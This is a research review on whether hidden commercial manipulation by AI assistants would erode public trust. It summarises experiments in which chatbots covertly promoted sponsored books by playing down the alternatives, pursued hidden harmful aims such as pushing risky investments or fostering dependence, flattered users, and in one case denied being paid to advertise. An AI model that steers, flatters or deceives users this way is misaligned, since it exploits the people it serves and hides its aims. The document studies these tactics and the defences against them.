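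A single confidently wrong answer lowered bets by half a cent, which could be due to chance. Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, and adding more did not lower them further. Recovery was very slow. Over the last 20 questions of a later round of the experiment, players who had seen five such mistakes judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, almost as often as players who had seen none (92%). Yet they still bet only 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 cents for players who had seen none, and this caution cost them money.

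The loss of trust also spread to other types of questions. When the AI made confident mistakes only on maths or only on trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. This spillover occurred within one system, so it does not show that people would also distrust another company's assistant.

The bets are an imperfect measure of trust because players bet on their own judgement, not on the AI. A player certain that the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents, so a low bet may mean only that the player no longer knew how to read the AI's confidence. The game also took less than seven minutes on average. It told players immediately whether each answer was right, which assistants rarely do. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the effect.

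These results are less at odds with those of Biswas and colleagues than they appear. Five confident mistakes in a row are a lot of evidence, and people who revise their beliefs slowly would also be slow to regain trust. The estimate that people revise at half the ideal rate pools right and wrong answers, so it doesn't rule out a stronger reaction to mistakes.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found that trust depended on when a mistake happened and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy. They showed 364 people an image classifier labelling 14 pictures. Most participants saw it make one mistake, at the start, at the end or at a random point, and a comparison group saw none. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit the effect of timing by arranging outputs so that a session ends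 well. The participants were watching a classifier and not asking for advice, but an assistant that ends every conversation on a success might benefit in the same way.

### Following advice without checking it

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory on whether people check what assistants tell them. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers about where they looked for health information. Only 63 had used chatbots for this, of whom 30 said they had followed the advice and 12 said they had cross-checked it. If both answers referred to the same advice, at least 18 people followed it without cross-checking.

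The group is too small for precise figures. If the 63 were a random sample of chatbot users, the true share who follow the advice could plausibly be from 36% to 60%, and the share who cross-check from 11% to 30%. The sample was not random, since they all did paid online tasks and had chosen to use chatbots for health questions when most participants had not. Yun and Bickmore also relied on what people remembered doing.

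In Yun and Bickmore's survey, people followed chatbots' advice less often than information from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, and they also checked it less often. Yet they rated the quality and trustworthiness of all these sources about the same. Some users may not have bothered to check advice that they never meant to act on, so the low rate of checking, often read as a sign of trust, may not be one here. Yun and Bickmore cannot tell from totals alone, and a better survey would ask whether people checked before they acted.

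### Competence is easier to judge than loyalty

Nearly everything described above concerns an assistant's competence, and very little concerns whether it serves the user. A confident tone, a long explanation and a good record on earlier questions can all suggest competence, though some of these are poor evidence of it, and none shows whether a manufacturer paid for the recommendation.

Experience helps users judge a chatbot's advice less than it helped players in a betting game, where they saw within seconds that an answer was wrong. If an assistant steers the runner to a decent shoe when a better one was available for $30 less, she will run in it happily and count the advice as a success, because she never sees the better shoe. If trust carries over between tasks as Biswas and colleagues found, an assistant's skill at things she can check, such as correcting her emails, will also raise her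 trust in advice she cannot check.

Some cues seem to be about loyalty, and these are easy to fake. In the donation experiment, people who felt that their adviser agreed with them and reassured them also rated it as less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both ChatGPT and human advisers. The same people gave both ratings, so perhaps those who already liked an adviser rated it well on everything. Still, agreeing with people is an old sales technique. Maier and colleagues also found that ChatGPT gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials when asked to decide directly, but suggested giving much less in conversation. It adapted to the person it was talking to, as good advisers often do and good salesmen do too.

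Shared values are no safer as a guide. To build their advisers, Park and colleagues had a language model argue both sides of eight dilemmas from either of two competing values, and it could do this for all eight. An assistant that knows the runner cares about the environment can therefore appeal to that value whichever shoe it recommends, praising the sponsor's for its recycled sole or a rival's for lasting longer.

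A user would have more reason to trust a shopping assistant if its advice cost the company money, for instance if it said that her old shoes were good for another 200 miles. But she would need to know how the company makes its money to recognise such advice. Even then, the company might give up the sale of a pair of shoes to win her trust and sell her a holiday later.

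## Four views of what hidden manipulation would do to public trust

Users find it hard to judge whether an assistant serves them, so public trust might survive a lot of hidden manipulation, or it might collapse once somebody exposed a case. Some people expect one scandal to damage trust in every assistant (the spillover view). Others expect people to keep trusting assistants, or at least using them, much as before (the survival view). AI companies argue that they can keep trust by designing their products well (the design view), though they disagree about how. Some philosophers and researchers think it would be right for trust to fall somewhat, because people should trust assistants only as far as the assistants deserve it (the trustworthiness view).

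Hardly anyone defends any of these views in full. Most of the arguments come from companies explaining a business decision or from researchers discussing narrower questions, and some of the research supports two of the views.

### One scandal would damage trust in all assistants

Suppose a newspaper reports that a manufacturer has been secretly paying the company behind the runner's assistant to recommend its shoes. On the spillover view, she will trust both that assistant and its rivals less, and so ask all of them for less advice. This will happen only if someone discovers the manipulation and publishes it, the news lowers trust in the assistant concerned, users fail to tell assistants apart, and people who trust assistants less also use them less.

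Hidden manipulation could be exposed even if ordinary users never notice it. A payment scheme involves advertisers, engineers and sales staff, any of whom might talk. Futurism's *Going the Other Way* reports that the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in a New York Times essay in February 2026, warning that advertisements might let the company manipulate people by methods that nobody can yet understand or stop. Hitzig was describing a risk, not exposing a scheme, but her essay shows that insiders may speak up. Some users are already suspicious. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist, mentions widespread speculation among users who think they see paid placements in ChatGPT's answers.

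News of manipulation might also hurt trust more than news of a faulty product, because people talk to an assistant much as they would to an adviser. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) write that feeling betrayed by a car makes little sense, but that the difference between a person and a machine is less clear with a system that speaks our language. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports that shoppers thought less of their choices after learning that a chatbot had manipulated them, and that shoppers who had used a search page showed no such change. The paper suggests that trust built through conversation may be "uniquely fragile once commercial intent is revealed".

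The case for the third premise rests partly on how the press covers misconduct. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that commentators take one glaring failure, such as that of Enron's auditors, and suggest that the whole profession is like that. Good conduct gets no coverage, so nothing corrects the impression. O'Neill considers this a lazy use of examples, but generalizing may be more justified with AI assistants, because the runner cannot see what shaped any assistant's answers. A report about one company is therefore some evidence of what its rivals are able to do and might gain from doing.

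Supporters of the spillover view can cite Perplexity, an AI search company that has sold advertisements, as evidence for the last premise. A Perplexity executive told the Financial Times that users have to believe they are getting the best possible answer to keep using the product and paying for it. The executive said the trouble with advertisements was that "a user would just start doubting everything". Perplexity labeled its advertisements, and secret ones would presumably be worse.

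The main weakness of the argument is that it needs all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. The effect can also shrink at each step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all users hear the news. Those users lose 20 points of trust (out of 100) in the manipulative assistant and 10 points in its rivals, and every 10 points of lost trust reduces use by 5%. Average trust in the rivals then falls by 5 points and their use by 2.5%, so every premise could be true and the damage still be small.

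### Trust, or at least use, would survive

The survival view rests on two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that people will not notice manipulation and so will keep trusting the assistant. The second is that they may well notice and trust it less, but will keep using it much as before because they find it too useful to give up.

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, make the best case that hidden manipulation would not affect trust. They argue that people trust chatbots because they are fluent, seem human, reply quickly and consistently, and save effort. A secret payment changes none of these, so the runner's assistant would be just as articulate and quick with a sponsor behind it. They contrast this with factory automation, where operators receive training, know the system's limits and build trust by watching it perform. Chatbot users mostly get no such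 training, and, they write, "ignorance can sustain trust".

Some forms of steering are also hard to notice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* found that the models' influence came more from playing down the alternatives than from praising the sponsored products. An assistant could describe the sponsor's shoe fairly and give each rival one flat sentence, and the runner would find no false statement to object to. Qiu and Mei add that users cannot discount influence they cannot perceive, and that the effects of framing build up over many conversations with nothing to make them expire.

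Exposure would weaken this argument, since people would then know about the manipulation, but it would leave the argument from usefulness intact. Paaßen and colleagues point out that someone who distrusts a piece of software often has to choose between using it anyway and giving it up, which may mean losing too much. Employers and welfare offices sometimes leave people no choice. Web search may be another example, although the essay on Schneier on Security uses it to make a different point. According to the essay, Google's search results now serve the company more than its users, and paid placements are at times indistinguishable from ordinary results. Yet Google has remained dominant. The essay also notes that a US court ruled Google a monopolist, so the example may show only that people stay when they have few alternatives, whereas someone who is fed up with one AI assistant can open another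 in a minute.

If the survival view is right, the main victims are the people who get bad advice, and no scandal helps them. The runner pays $30 too much for her shoes, the manufacturer benefits, and the company that runs the assistant loses no customers. The view is therefore more reassuring for companies than for users, and none of the researchers whose work supports it seems to find it reassuring. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* describes lasting influence that almost nobody notices as the most worrying combination. It also suggests that people may get better at detecting AI persuasion as they become familiar with it, which would gradually weaken the first argument.

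### Companies can keep trust by design

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that an assistant should serve its users and that its makers can ensure that it does. They disagree about whether it can carry advertisements.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published on January 16, 2026 under Fidji Simo's name, argues that whether AI widens opportunity or deepens existing divides depends on who can use it, and that many people cannot or will not pay much. Advertisements would help fund the free version and ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI says that, under a rule it calls answer independence, advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are always separate and labelled. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, let users switch off personalisation, always offer an ad-free paid version,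 and not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

If OpenAI keeps that rule, its argument is strong. The runner gets the same advice she would have got without advertisements, and she can discount the sponsor's message because she knows it is an advertisement. Refusing advertisements also has a downside for people who cannot pay. OpenAI's launch statement, *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026) ("Testing ads in ChatGPT"), gives some idea of this downside, since free users who opt out of advertisements get fewer messages a day. In a March update, OpenAI said it had seen no effect on its measures of consumer trust.

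But users have to take it on trust that the answers are independent of advertising. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that people without access to the training data or the fine-tuning cannot check whether a company has tweaked the answers to favour a product. Labelling an advertisement does not help them check the answer above it. OpenAI also hopes that users will soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before buying. The steering would be open, but a hurried user might confuse this commercial conversation with the independent one next to it.

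Anthropic set out the opposite policy in *Claude is a space to think*, a post that VICE dates to February 4, 2026. The post says that Claude will show no sponsored links and that advertisers will not influence its answers. Its main argument is about incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertising has reason only to explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with advertising also has reason to consider whether it can sell the user something. The two aims often coincide, but the user cannot tell when they do not, and Anthropic says that users should not have to second-guess the advice.

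Anthropic objects even to advertisements that stay outside the answer, because they reward a company for prolonging conversations, when the most helpful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent directly addresses this worry. The disagreement is therefore about whether a company can keep such a promise for years when breaking it would bring in more revenue. Anthropic thinks the history of ad-supported products suggests it can't, since advertising tends to expand and to blur boundaries that were once clear.

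A further point in Anthropic's post seems to me more troubling for answer independence than the argument from history.

Developers do not yet fully understand how the goals they set shape a model's behaviour, so an advertising incentive could have effects nobody intended. A company might then break its own rule without knowing it.

Anthropic has commercial reasons for this position. It earns money from subscriptions and business contracts, and it has used the absence of ads to attract customers. PPC Land describes Anthropic's Super Bowl commercial, in which a chatbot giving fitness advice suddenly promotes insoles that make the wearer taller. Anthropic concedes that its choice has drawbacks and that opt-in ads might avoid some of the problems with advertising. It says it may revisit the policy and promises to explain why if it does. It also plans features that would let Claude handle purchases.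 An ad-free policy removes one motive for steering users, but it does not stop outsiders from planting pages or tampering with an assistant's memory.

Perplexity introduced advertisements in 2024 and began removing them in late 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026). Its executives gave user trust as the reason. The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"* reports that advertisements made users question every answer, but the executive it quotes only predicted that a user "would" start doubting. Perplexity also had commercial reasons. It had stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025 while struggling to make money from AI search, according to the market research company EMARKETER, so it may not have given up much. Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising*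 adds that the company could return to advertising or might never need it.

Schneier and his co-author give the fullest case that advertising invites manipulation. They argue that Google's advertising model is the only proven way to make money from search. Google has earned more than $1.6 trillion from advertising since 2001, and it typically gets 80% to 90% of its revenue that way. They think AI companies that move into search will face the same pressure, with a more persuasive tool. An assistant can answer a traveller's particular doubts about a hotel, and the traveller cannot tell whether the hotel chain pays for each mention. The two reviews of persuasion research they cite found AI about as persuasive as people. That may still be enough to cause concern, since a company can run millions of these conversations at once.

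The essay leaves open the possibility of trust. It calls for commitments that outsiders can verify, rights over personal data, compulsory disclosure of paid endorsements, and publicly run AI models. Qiu and Mei likewise set conditions for commercial interventions. An intervention must be ethically permissible, and users, auditors or regulators must be able to identify it, estimate how the answer would have differed without it, and contest it, for instance by opting out. A company that cannot meet these conditions has to refuse advertising or accept the risk to its reputation. This version of the design view is more demanding than either company's because it does not depend on believing the company.

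### Some loss of trust would be right

The companies' arguments mostly take it for granted that keeping trust is good. O'Neill disputes this. Trust is useful to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, she argues, and misplaced trust is useful mainly to people who want to dupe others. In O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*,

 a talk on the same theme, she calls more trust "a stupid aim" and gives the example of the savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff. The right aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest.

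To do this, people have to judge whether somebody is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. *What makes a Good Auditor?* adds that other people's trust is no substitute for this judgement. O'Neill rejects, for example, an advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

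A company cannot rebuild trust by itself, because trust is something other people give. It can only behave well and provide simple evidence that it does. O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a reason to believe what it says. A company behind an assistant might do something similar by promising compensation if an auditor found that payments had changed the assistant's answers.

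In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, Alglave (2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that act for people, imagining her grandmother renewing a passport through one. The builders can offer only justification for trust, such as a record of where information came from, limits on what the system may do, and a practical way to correct mistakes. If they leave these unclear, Alglave thinks her grandmother should not trust the system.

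Evidence of honesty is scarcest where people most need it. O'Neill herself says that the untrustworthy have to hide what they are, and hidden manipulation is a clear case. She also warns that formal checks often produce material that only experts can use. A 200-page audit, for example, would not help the runner choose a pair of shoes. Her account of the results is not quite consistent. In the lecture she describes a decline in public trust during decades of stricter accountability, but in the talk she finds little sign of a decline in the polls. Her point about usable evidence doesn't depend on which is right.

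Paaßen and colleagues go further and argue that distrust can be justified even when a system passes its checks. They define healthy distrust as an appropriate careful or negative attitude, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in a particular setting. Their example is an insurer that uses a certified system to predict illnesses and set premiums. Customers have reason to be wary because the insurer would profit from overestimating their risks, even if it does not do so. The runner has similar grounds for wariness if the company behind her assistant earns money from shoe sales. Gulati and Oliver similarly suggest thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople who work for the organisation that runs them.

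Healthy distrust is selective. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "competence trust" for belief in an assistant's skills and "alignment trust" for belief in the motives of the assistant or its developer. After a case of secret payment is exposed, the runner has good reason to lose alignment trust in the company, but no new reason to doubt that the assistant can correct her emails.

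Whether distrust should spread to other assistants depends on how much people trusted them to begin with. Some spread can correct excessive trust, but too much can leave people trusting the other assistants less accurately than before. Suppose people give each of two assistants 80 points of trust out of 100. One turns out to be manipulative and deserves 40, while the other deserves 70. If the scandal lowers trust in both by 10 points, people judge both more accurately than before. If it lowers trust in both by 30, they judge the manipulative one more accurately still, but they now trust the other 20 points too little, where before they trusted it 10 points too much.

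The trustworthiness view has drawbacks that its supporters acknowledge. Paaßen and colleagues cite research in which a distrustful frame of mind made people better at resisting false information but also more likely to reject true information. They accept that distrust may lead people to pass up useful tools, and that many people lack the experience or time to distrust well. Gulati and Oliver add that people may withdraw trust from the wrong company, since one that is open about its system's errors and its use of personal data may lose trust for that openness while a secretive rival keeps it.

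### Five questions on which the views differ

| Question | Spillover view | Survival view | Design view | Trustworthiness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do users notice? | Not necessarily, but somebody exposes it | Mostly not | They can if companies keep advertising visible | Often not, so they need evidence they can use |
| How do they react when told? | Their trust falls sharply | Their trust falls little, or they carry on regardless | It depends on whether the company kept its promises | They should trust the guilty company's motives less |
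| Does distrust spread to other assistants? | Yes, to all of them | Little, or with little effect | Less, if companies differ in ways users can see | It should spread only where trust was too high |
| Does lower trust reduce use? | Yes | Hardly | Users move to assistants that have earned their trust | They should rely less on advice they cannot check |
| Do labels or provenance help? | Not enough to contain a scandal | Little, because few people look | Yes, if the design is right | Only if they are accurate and ordinary users understand them |

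Within the design view, OpenAI expects separate, labelled advertisements to leave trust intact, while Perplexity's executives expected even labelled ones to cause doubt. The trustworthiness view is mostly about what people ought to do, so a fall in trust could not confirm or refute it without an independent measure of how much the assistants deserved trust.

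## Whether users notice manipulation, and how they react when told

Researchers can test whether people notice hidden manipulation by building an assistant that manipulates them and asking afterwards what they noticed. They usually reveal the deception in a debriefing at the end of the experiment, so some studies also record how people react.

### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports the most detailed of these experiments, which is about shopping. In January and February 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers' software randomly marked a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so a shopper unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about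 20% of the time.

Participants shopped in one of five ways. The first group used a search page that listed sponsored books first. The second talked to a chatbot that put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The third group's chatbot had instructions to persuade them to choose sponsored books. The fourth group used the same persuasive chatbot but got a warning that it would promote some books, and each of those books had a "Sponsored" label. The fifth group's chatbot had instructions to persuade shoppers without letting them notice. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

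| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Named the right books, if they reported bias | Detection score | Kept the book before and after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | 33.1%, 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | 30.3%, 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 37.6%, 32.4% |
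| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | 38.8%, 33.8% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | 38.2%, 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made little difference, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect with all five models. The persuaded shoppers didn't seem to mind. They rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5, the same as shoppers with the neutral chatbot and higher than those with the search page (3.85), and they were about as confident as everyone else that their book would suit them.

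The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the labels may have helped somewhat. This comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the researchers tested the unlabelled chatbot in January and the labelled one in February, with different participants.

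Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive. Compared with the search page, open persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 39 percentage points, and concealed persuasion raised it by 18. A company that wanted to avoid notice would lose about half the effect, at least with these models, but might still find the rest worthwhile.

### How many shoppers noticed

After the shopping task, the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

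The average score for open persuasion was low, at 17.9%, mainly because most shoppers noticed nothing. Only 22.3% reported any bias, but they usually knew which books the chatbot was pushing: the books they named were sponsored 80.1% of the time (0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179). With concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias and the average score fell to 9.5%.

Even these figures may overstate how many people saw through the persuasion. About 11% of shoppers reported bias when the system had only put sponsored books first, and they were not much better than chance at identifying the sponsored books. Some of those reports were probably guesses or reflected a general suspicion of anything that sells. The share reporting bias under concealed persuasion was not reliably higher than that 11%. The researchers also prompted shoppers to consider whether the assistant was biased, and people who get shopping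 advice outside a study receive no such prompt.

In the labelled-chatbot group, by contrast, the researchers had told everyone that the chatbot would promote some books, yet only 39.9% reported bias. Some may have missed the labels, and others may have seen them but decided that openly labelled promotion wasn't bias, in which case the question undercounts the people who noticed. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Someone can know that a book is sponsored without realising that this is why the chatbot said so little about the other four.

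### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots persuaded people. They listed eleven tactics and had three newer models check every book description for each, counting a tactic as present only if all three agreed. Under open persuasion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for the unsponsored books, and flat, perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. Outright false claims in favour of sponsored books were rare.

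Tactics that played down the alternatives best predicted whether a shopper would choose a sponsored book. Shoppers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose one when the chatbot added caveats to every unsponsored book and to none of the sponsored ones than when it treated both kinds alike. The difference was 19 points when it described only the unsponsored books flatly, and 12 points when it linked only the sponsored books to the shopper's tastes. Praise had no significant association with the shopper's choice.

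These are associations, because the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. The models chose them in response to each shopper. For example, if a shopper said early on that a sponsored thriller sounded perfect, the chatbot might then have dismissed the other books in a sentence each, but she would have chosen the thriller anyway. The result for praise is even harder to interpret, because nearly every sponsored book received it, which left almost no conversations without praise for comparison. A better test would instruct some chatbots only to praise the sponsored books and others only to play down the other books.

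### What shoppers did after the debriefing

Before revealing anything, the researchers offered each participant a choice between the book and a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, which seems too strong, since most participants in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. The similar rates do show that persuaded shoppers valued their books about as much as other shoppers did.

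The researchers then explained the experiment, told participants which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share of participants who kept the book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by 1.2 points with the search page, though this last drop could be due to chance. In the open persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, while 5 switched the other way. Even after these drops, persuaded shoppers kept their books about as often as people who had used the search page.

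Some people clearly did react against having been steered. There is less support for Salvi and colleagues' suggestion that conversation itself makes trust fragile. It depends on comparing the search group with the neutral chatbot group, and their falls differed by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. Persuasion also left more people with a choice they might regret, since 61% of the open persuasion group had chosen a sponsored book, compared with 22% of those who searched. If only people with sponsored books changed their minds, the net fall was about 5 for every 100 such people after a search and 8 or 9 after open persuasion. On that assumption, most of the difference between the two groups comes from how many people the chatbot steered, and less from how strongly each person reacted.

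The labelled group's result is the most puzzling, because these shoppers had seen which books were sponsored, yet the share who kept them fell by as much as in the groups without labels. Perhaps they learned only from the debriefing that the chatbot had been instructed to argue for those books.

The experiment measured how much people valued a book a few minutes after making their choice, but not whether they trusted the chatbot less or would use it again. A shopper might keep her book because she likes it but never ask that chatbot for advice again, or take the dollar in annoyance and still go back to ChatGPT. Participants also had no history with the chatbot, and they heard about the manipulation from researchers who had designed it for a study. A user who reads in a newspaper that a shoe company has been paying for her own assistant's recommendations might be angrier, or might ignore the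 news.

### An earlier experiment with hidden advertisements

An older experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), did ask people about trust. Its 179 participants used a chatbot for everyday tasks such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter. Some used a normal version, some used one that worked product advertisements into its answers, and some used one that also showed a small "Sponsored" link under each answer with an advertisement. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

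Before anybody mentioned advertising, participants rated GPT-4o with hidden advertisements higher than any other version for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance. The advertising instructions did not improve a smaller model's performance on six standard tests of ability. It did about as well with them as without them on four tests and slightly worse on two. One reason for the high ratings may be that the advertisements came with links, which some participants took for sources. One wrote that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact order of the ratings may not mean much.

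Between two thirds and seven eighths of participants in the groups with advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant saw two online course providers mentioned and assumed the chatbot named them because they were popular. About half of the participants shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it. GPT-4o's answers with advertisements scored lower on every measure when they included the link, but they still scored higher than its advertisement-free answers for helpfulness and credibility.

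Around 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertisements, but the chatbot was also the system steering them. One participant complained that it had first denied being paid to advertise.

When the questionnaire turned to advertising, participants called advertisements in chatbot answers manipulative and intrusive. Some said they felt angry or tricked, and 22 said the advertisements had lowered their trust. But many of these comments were about the idea of advertising in chatbots, and people who had seen no advertisements also objected to it. Tang and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the chatbot's answers again, so the study did not measure how far trust fell.

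Based on this work, Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, advise users to look for disclosure text, be suspicious of little-known brands and watch for sudden changes of tone. These checks might help users spot a clumsy advertisement for a calorie-tracking app, but they would be less useful against a chatbot that promotes a famous shoe by describing its rivals without enthusiasm.

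### Hidden aims outside shopping

An assistant can also have a hidden aim other than selling a product. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for practical or personal advice. The assistant had a hidden aim in four of the six versions they tested. For example, it might try to steer a user who asked whether to start investing toward high-risk investments, or to make a lonely user depend on it for company. Other harmful aims included getting people to work longer hours and to give up personal data.

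Shen and colleagues measured how far each conversation moved the user's beliefs, then tried four existing automated methods for spotting manipulative language. The methods' scores did not track the change in belief. The number of recognisable tricks in a conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences the user. Users who watch for tricks to protect themselves could have the same problem.

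Flattery may be the easiest form of influence to miss, because it feels like good judgement. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes experiments in which participants trusted flattering answers more, were more likely to use the models again, and often called the models "objective" or "fair" even when the models only repeated the participants' own views. The questionnaire in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measures trust in an assistant's morals separately from trust in its abilities, much like the distinction between alignment trust and competence trust. A flattering assistant could earn trust in its morals without deserving it.

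Influence can also go unnoticed when the AI isn't giving advice. The Transmitter and Scientific American report a study in which people wrote about contested issues, such as the death penalty, while an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. The writers' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most of them considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people beforehand did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not undo it.

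### Trust before and after the truth comes out

The most direct evidence on trust comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Shen and colleagues' design. In the study, 488 Americans asked for advice from an assistant that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim, and the researchers measured their trust at several points. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted the chat after the third reply to say that the assistant could be manipulative. From then on, it flagged replies that used a manipulative tactic, and users could click to see the relevant phrase and the aim it might serve.

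Without the flags, participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 in the direction the assistant was steering them, compared with 3.3 points with the flags. Participants in both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, including those the assistant had misled.

Participants without flags mostly trusted that the assistant had good intentions, rating their trust at an average of 5.02 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.51 among those with flags. The researchers then told everyone about the hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again.

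| Rating of the advice (1 to 7) | No flags, before being told | No flags, after | Flags, before being told | Flags, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The news lowered people's opinion of the advice, but by less than might be expected. Participants without flags still rated the advice slightly above the midpoint for helpfulness, even though they had just learned that the assistant had been trying to harm their interests. Their intention to act on it fell by only 0.61 points. Some of the advice may have been sensible, since a manipulative assistant can say many true things while pursuing its goal.

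The timing of the disclosure also seems to matter. Both groups knew about the hidden aim by the end, yet those who had seen flags during the conversation still rated the advice lower. Learning about an adviser's motive after accepting the advice may not fully undo the first impression. But the flags also repeatedly pointed out particular tactics, so the difference may be due to how much people learned as well as when they learned it.

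Smith and colleagues also asked people about AI assistants in general, before the conversation and again after the debriefing. They asked whether people would be comfortable acting on an assistant's advice without double-checking it, which is close to the definition of trust used here. The average fell from 3.29 to 2.99 among people without flags and from 3.47 to 3.07 among those with them. Ratings of assistants' honesty fell more, from 5.03 to 4.52 without flags and from 4.83 to 4.26 with them. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind hardly changed among people without flags but fell by 0.43 points among those with them.

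These falls are modest, and the experiment does not show exactly what caused them. Every participant talked to a manipulative assistant and was then told the truth about it, so there was no group that had an honest conversation or never learned of the deception. Participants may also have felt that they ought to give lower ratings after just reading that the assistant had manipulated them. Smith and colleagues did not ask again a week later. They also did not ask participants to rate their beliefs again after the debriefing, so it is unclear whether the 15-point shift went away once people knew where it came from. The sentence-completion study suggests it may not have.

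DISARM also had information that no ordinary user would have, because the manipulative assistant reported which tactic it was using. When two researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all.

### Warnings that work and warnings that don't

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning in two experiments, in which 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a model instructed to change their minds. The warning, which only some participants read beforehand, said that language models can be confident but wrong, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Without it, attitudes moved about 8 points out of 100 in the model's direction. The warning cut this shift roughly in half.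 In the second experiment, also telling people which way the model would argue made no clear difference.

The notice had no significant effect on trust in generative AI as a whole, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.7. On the same scale, willingness to act without checking fell by 5 to 7 points in Smith and colleagues' experiment, and belief in assistants' honesty fell by 9 or 10. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it fits the idea that people take a warning about what AI can do as a reason to be careful in the current conversation, and take proof that an assistant has manipulated them as evidence about assistants in general.

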